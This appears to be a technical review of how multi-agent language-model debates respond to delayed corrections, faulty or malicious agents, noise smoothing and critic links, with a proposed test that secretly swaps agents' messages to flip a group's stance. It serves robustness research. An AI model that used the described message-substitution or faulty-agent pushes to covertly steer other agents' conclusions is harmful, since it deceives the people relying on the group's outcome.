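Checking a claim takes time. When the checker replies, the agents may have moved on, so the correction applies to an opinion they no longer hold. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, works out how strong such corrections can be before they destabilise a group. Let e_i(t) be agent i's error, its opinion minus the true value. The model is

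e(t+1) = A e(t) − β e(t − τ) + f

Here A is the matrix of averaging weights, β is the strength of the correction, τ is its delay in rounds, and f is a constant push from faulty agents. A excludes agents that know the truth and never change their opinions, so its rows can sum to less than one. Itkin assumes any two agents give each other equal weight.

Averaging multiplies certain patterns of error by a fixed factor each round. Call this factor the pattern's multiplier, a (in this section, a does not stand for attachment to first opinions). The checker corrects every agent equally strongly, so the patterns don't mix. Without the push, each one follows its own equation:

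e(t+1) = a e(t) − β e(t − τ)

For a delay of two rounds, trying e(t) = zᵗ gives z³ − a z² + β = 0. The error dies out exactly when all three solutions for z are below 1 in absolute value. If a is between 0 and 1, Itkin proves that a pair of complex solutions, which represent swings, reaches 1 first as β increases. At that point the equation factors as

z³ − a z² + β = (z² − c z + 1)(z + β)

for some number c. Matching the z² terms gives c = a + β, and matching the z terms gives βc = 1. Hence β² + aβ = 1, and the limit on the correction is

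β = (√(a² + 4) − a) / 2

This is about 0.65 when a = 0.9. Suppose the error has been 1 for several rounds when the corrections begin. With β = 0.5, the error overshoots to −0.76, swings back to 0.53 and gradually dies out. With β = 0.7, it goes through growing swings of −1.19, 1.39, −1.49 and 1.71, because the checker keeps correcting for two rounds after the error has gone.

| Delay in rounds, τ | Limit on β when a = 0.9 | Limit on β as a approaches 1 |
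|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.28 |

If every multiplier is between 0 and 1, the largest one sets the limit for the whole group. In the DeGroot example, the three agents in a line have multipliers of 1, 0.5 and 0, which give limits of 0.62, 0.78 and 1 at a delay of two. The multiplier of 1 belongs to the pattern in which all agents have the same error. With β = 0.7, the agents would therefore come to agree with one another while their shared opinion swings around the truth.

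A group can be well within this stability limit and still settle on the wrong side of the threshold. Under a constant push f, a stable pattern settles at an error of f/(1 − a + β). If the truth is 0.6, a = 0.9 and β = 0.3, a push of −0.05 per round leaves the group at 0.475, below the threshold of 0.5. The flip margin is 0.04 per round, whatever the delay. Doubling β to 0.6 raises this margin to 0.07, but at a delay of two it also brings the group close to instability.

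Itkin also considers delayed messages between agents. If the messages and the corrections have the same delay, their effects add up, and at a delay of two, β + (1 − a) must stay below 0.62 for every pattern. The three agents in a line exceed this limit even without a checker, because one of their patterns has a = 0. This happens because the model also delays an agent's view of its own opinion. Agents that average their own latest opinion with old messages from others can't leave the range of their starting opinions.

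When there are only enough correctors for a few agents, Itkin assigns them one at a time, each to the agent whose correction most reduces a total sensitivity score. The score adds up how far a constant push on each agent would move that agent's own resting opinion. In an example with three tightly linked clusters of five, eight correctors assigned this way cut the score from 9.1 to 2.3. Choosing the agents with the most links cut it only to 2.9, worse than the 2.5 from random choice. Itkin has not tried this method on language models.

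### Numeric debates with a delayed correction

Itkin first checked the stability limit in a simulation of ten agents, with a correction that levelled off for large errors. Swings appeared at 1.017 times the predicted limit for delays of one, two and three rounds. Itkin increased the correction in steps of about 3% of the limit, and 1.017 was the first step above the limit, so the test could not have shown closer agreement. But the simulated agents followed a formula much like the one behind the prediction.

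Real language models took part in numeric debates, in which three agents estimated the answers to eight questions. A program that knew the right answers gave each agent a suggested estimate:

suggestion = current estimate − 0.5 × (error some rounds earlier)

The prompt instructed agents to follow the suggestion and their peers' estimates and to use no outside knowledge. An agent that followed the suggestion exactly would have a = 1 and β = 0.5. These values are stable without a delay, where the limit is 2, but unstable with a five-round delay, where the limit is 0.28.

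For Qwen3.6-35B, the standard deviation of the group's error over time rose from 0.05 without a delay to 0.26 with one, relative to a scale set for each question. It rose on all eight questions for this model and for four of the other five. The result for the sixth, Mistral-Nemo, was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). With the delay, 58% to 100% of each model's runs clearly overshot the truth in both directions, compared with at most 4% without it.

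A stable agent can overshoot too. With a delay of five and a correction of 0.2, below the limit of 0.28, an ideal agent that starts with an error of 1 still swings to −0.6 before it settles. The debates therefore show that models pass on a delayed correction when told to follow it, which is also Itkin's conclusion, but they don't show that swings start to grow at 0.28. Corrections of 0.2 and 0.35 would test that, in discussions much longer than the 22 recorded rounds, because swings grow or shrink slowly near the limit.

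The comparison across models is also exploratory. The original plan was to count only runs in which the estimates moved noticeably, but two models had no such runs without a delay. Itkin's September revision also corrects the delay lengths, which the stored data had labelled as one and six rounds. The paper originally had a stronger title, *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief*.

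### Four hundred factual questions

Most real checkers write notes about evidence instead of computing a number. Itkin tested this in September 2026 on 400 factual questions, half from PsiloQA and half from TruthfulQA. Three copies of a Qwen model answered each question over 48 recorded states, alongside four fixed peers that always gave wrong answers. Another call to the same model acted as the checker. It read a short piece of evidence and commented on either the latest answers or those from five rounds earlier.

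Itkin planned to measure how much the share of wrong agents varied over the second half of each discussion. But agents declined to answer about 27% of the time on PsiloQA and 12% on TruthfulQA, and a refusal is neither right nor wrong. Itkin therefore calculated the smallest and largest effects that delay could have had under any scoring of the missing answers. These ranged from −0.21 to +0.21 on PsiloQA and from −0.14 to +0.13 on TruthfulQA, so the study can't show whether delay increased or reduced the variation.

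A later analysis treated refusals as a separate outcome. With the delay, the share of answers labelled wrong varied slightly more, by 0.003 on PsiloQA and 0.002 on TruthfulQA, but both confidence intervals included zero and had upper bounds no higher than 0.014. An assisting language model did much of the labelling, after it had seen some of the overall results. If the labels are right, the variation is unlikely to have increased much on average, though agents could still have swung between right answers and refusals. On TruthfulQA, agents refused 1.2 percentage points less often with the delay, but this doesn't mean they were right more often.

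Even a clear result would have been hard to compare with the theory, because Itkin did not estimate β for the written comments. Without it, the formula could not predict whether a five-round delay should have destabilised these groups. The study also had no runs without a checker. Itkin writes that applying the model to real discussions would require separately measuring where they settle and how they respond to small changes near that point.

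### Fitting a linear rule to recorded discussions

Khan and Dey set deadlines for agreement using the Koopman operator, which turns any measurement of a group, such as the gap between two agents, into its expected value one round later. The operator is linear even if the agents' update rule isn't, because the expected next value of a sum of measurements is the sum of their expected next values. An exact description usually needs infinitely many measurements, so in practice researchers choose a finite list and accept some error.

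The method needs a number or list of numbers for each agent in each round, taken from several discussions by the same kind of group.

1. Subtract the group's mean from every opinion.
2. Calculate a list of measurements from the remaining differences. Khan and Dey use the differences themselves and 40 to 60 cosines of random combinations of them.
3. Use least squares to find the matrix that best predicts the next round's list from the current one.
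4. Find the matrix's eigenvalues. If the largest is below 1 in absolute value, the fitted disagreement dies out, and the size of that eigenvalue gives a deadline for agreement.

In one simulated group, about ten short discussions were enough to estimate the eigenvalue to within a few hundredths. Quadrupling the number of discussions reduced the error by only about 40%, because successive rounds of a discussion are not independent.

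Khan and Dey did check a certificate on unseen runs. They fitted the rule to 15 simulated debates and found an eigenvalue of 0.881, which gave a deadline of 24 rounds. In all 60 new debates, the majority answer did not change after round 24. Disagreement fell below the chosen level after 12.7 rounds on average. However, these agents were also formulas, and Khan and Dey leave testing on recorded language-model debates to future work.

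The certificate can fail when a group hardly converges. In one simulated group with a strong preference for similar opinions, the estimated eigenvalue was 0.983. The deadline formula gives 175 rounds for that value, but no run converged within 200. The procedure also discards eigenvalues of 0.985 or more, on the assumption that they describe a quantity the group conserves. If a group's slowest-fading disagreement had an eigenvalue of 0.99, the procedure would base the deadline on a disagreement that fades faster and set it too early. Khan and Dey now recommend issuing no deadline when the estimate is close to 1.

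Subtracting the mean also removes the information needed to predict a flip. Two groups whose averages settle at 0.45 and 0.55 can have the same differences between agents in every round, and so receive the same certificate. Predicting each group's stance would require a fit that keeps the mean.

### Adding noise to what an agent reads

Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems through Randomized Smoothing*, calculate how much an agent's inputs can change before its decision does. They use randomised smoothing, a method for certifying neural-network classifiers that involves adding random noise to the input many times and recording how often each decision comes out. If one decision is much more common than the others, a small change to the input cannot make a different one the most common.

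In their version, an agent reads numbers between 0 and 1, and the noise on each has a standard deviation of σ. Let p_A be the probability of the most common decision and p_B that of the runner-up. The most common decision stays the same for any change smaller than

r = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. In practice, one uses a low estimate of p_A and a high estimate of p_B to be cautious. With σ = 0.1, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, r is 0.128. An agent in a ring reads its own number and those of two neighbours, so one neighbour's number could change by up to 0.128, or all three numbers by up to 0.074 each. If the two decisions are "above 0.5" and "below 0.5", this is a flip margin for one agent in one round.

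The guarantee applies to the most common decision under noise, but the agents in the paper use the average of their noisy answers after dropping the most extreme ones, so it doesn't quite cover them. For example, if 60% of an agent's answers are 0.55 and 40% are 0.1, the most common decision is "above 0.5", but the average after dropping the highest and lowest tenth of the answers is 0.38, which is below 0.5.

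The argument is weaker for a group than for a single agent. Hu and colleagues argue that each smoothed agent multiplies a disturbance by about 1 − Φ(r/σ), which would be a tenth for the agent above. This doesn't follow from the theorem, and averaging agents are a counterexample. The noise has a mean of zero, so it doesn't change their average output. An agent that gives a neighbour a weight of 0.25 still passes on a quarter of that neighbour's false number.

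Smoothing helped in the experiment, which placed ten GPT-3.5-Turbo agents, some of them malicious, in a ring. The honest agents ended 0.125 away from their undisturbed positions without smoothing and 0.013 away with it. One likely reason is that the malicious agents lied only some of the time, so asking them repeatedly and dropping extreme answers removed many of the lies. Hu and colleagues report no values of r for these agents and did not compare disturbances smaller than r with larger ones. The method also needs numerical inputs, because adding this kind of noise to a sentence has no obvious meaning.

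### Networks with critics

Averaging models normally use non-negative weights, but some groups include critics whose job is to disagree. A signed network can represent this disagreement with negative links, where one agent moves away from another's position. *Dynamics over Signed Networks* (2017) explains the central idea, structural balance. A network is balanced if its agents fall into two camps, with only positive links inside each camp and only negative links between them. This holds exactly when no closed loop contains an odd number of negative links.

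Javed (2026), in *Graph-Theoretic Agreement Framework for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, applies this idea to language models. An agent's opinion y is the logarithm of the odds that it gives one answer rather than another, so zero is neutral. In the paper's matrix equation, agent i's opinion changes at the rate

sum over the agents j it reads of |σ_ij| × (sign of σ_ij × y_j − y_i)

where σ_ij is positive for support and negative for criticism. (The paper's equation for a single agent has the opposite sign for criticism.) Javed concludes that unbalanced groups diverge or oscillate forever, and that giving agents unequal expertise can make a group with critics agree.

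Neither conclusion follows from the matrix equation. If five agents all criticise one another equally strongly, the network is unbalanced, but the group settles at neutral without oscillating. An example in Javed's appendix also decays to neutral. The expertise weights do not appear in the equation, so they can't affect the outcome. In a connected, balanced group with two camps, the camps normally end at opposite opinions.

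In the experiment, groups of language models solved school mathematics problems. Javed reports that five mutually critical agents never converged and got no problems right, while a repaired network reached 92.4% accuracy. If this is correct, the result contradicts the matrix equation, which predicts that the mutually critical group will settle. Javed doesn't report link strengths estimated from the agents' messages, so the experiment can't test a numerical margin. A mirrored Hugging Face page for the *Graph-theoretic Agreement Framework* marks the paper as withdrawn and gives no reason.

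### How to test a predicted flip margin

Itkin, Khan and Dey, Hu and colleagues, and Javed do not report a structured singular value or a flip margin for any language-model group. Anand and Pappas tested a theoretical limit on the number of hostile agents, but that limit concerns whether a group can agree, not which stance it settles on.

The survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* calls the lack of formal stability proofs the central open problem in a related field, where language models supervise physical systems such as vehicles and power grids. It proposes a template for proving that if the system tolerates small disturbances, and the language model's errors stay below a known size with high probability, the combined system stays close to its target. A flip margin needs a similar bound on how far real agents depart from the fitted rule.

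A test could use the three agents in a line, for example. With s = 0.8, they settle at an average of 0.553, and the group reaches 0.5 if agent 2 moves 1/7 of its total weight from agent 1 to agent 3. An experimenter could cause this shift without changing the prompt instructions by secretly replacing agent 1's message to agent 2 with one from agent 3. Agent 2 gives agent 1 a quarter of its weight, so replacing the message in a randomly chosen 57% of rounds moves 1/7 of the total on average. This assumes that agent 2 gives the substitute the same weight as the original, which the experimenter should check separately.

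The first step is to fit the weights to undisturbed discussions, with error bars. Weights stated in a prompt can't replace fitted ones, because the agents that Flagg and Hernandez-Vargas tested usually moved toward agreement much more slowly than their stated weights implied. The error bars should come from refitting the rule to random selections of whole discussions, since rounds within a discussion are not independent. If the fitted range for s is 0.75 to 0.85, the margin for this link is between 0.12 and 0.16.

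The next step is to bound the remainder, the part of each update that the fitted rule misses. An experimenter can replay the same round many times and compare the agents' average answer with the rule's prediction. This can take many calls. If answers have a standard deviation of 0.1, it takes 400 replays to reduce the standard error to 0.005. Some replays should include swapped messages, because agents may depart further from the rule when they read something unusual.

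If the remainder is at most r and acts in the same direction every round, it can move the resting average by up to r/(1 − s). The table combines this bound with the uncertainty in s.

| Largest remainder per round | Predicted flip margin | Share of rounds with a swapped message |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.05 to 0.22 | 18% to 90% |
| 0.001 | 0.11 to 0.18 | 44% to 71% |

In the first row, the prediction is that the group stays in favour if the experimenter swaps messages in fewer than 18% of rounds and flips if they swap them in more than 90%. When s = 0.8, a remainder of about 0.011 would be enough to flip the group by itself, so the fitted rule would give no guarantee. For larger groups, which have more weights to estimate and more possible disturbances, the structured singular value would replace this hand calculation.

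The experimenter should write down the predictions before running any disturbed discussions, then choose swap rates just outside the predicted range, such as 40% and 75% in the second row. Each rate needs enough runs to tell a small shift from chance. If final averages vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.06, 36 runs give the mean to within about 0.02. At 40%, the fitted rule with s = 0.8 predicts an average of 0.516, which is only 0.016 above 0.5, so this test would need more runs.

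The same number of swaps in the opposite direction, with agent 1's messages replacing agent 3's, should raise the average. If those swaps also lower the average, the swapping itself is affecting the agents, and the test is weak evidence about the margin. For groups with two stable outcomes, the procedure must be run twice, once from each starting majority, because a rule fitted near one outcome may be badly wrong near the other.
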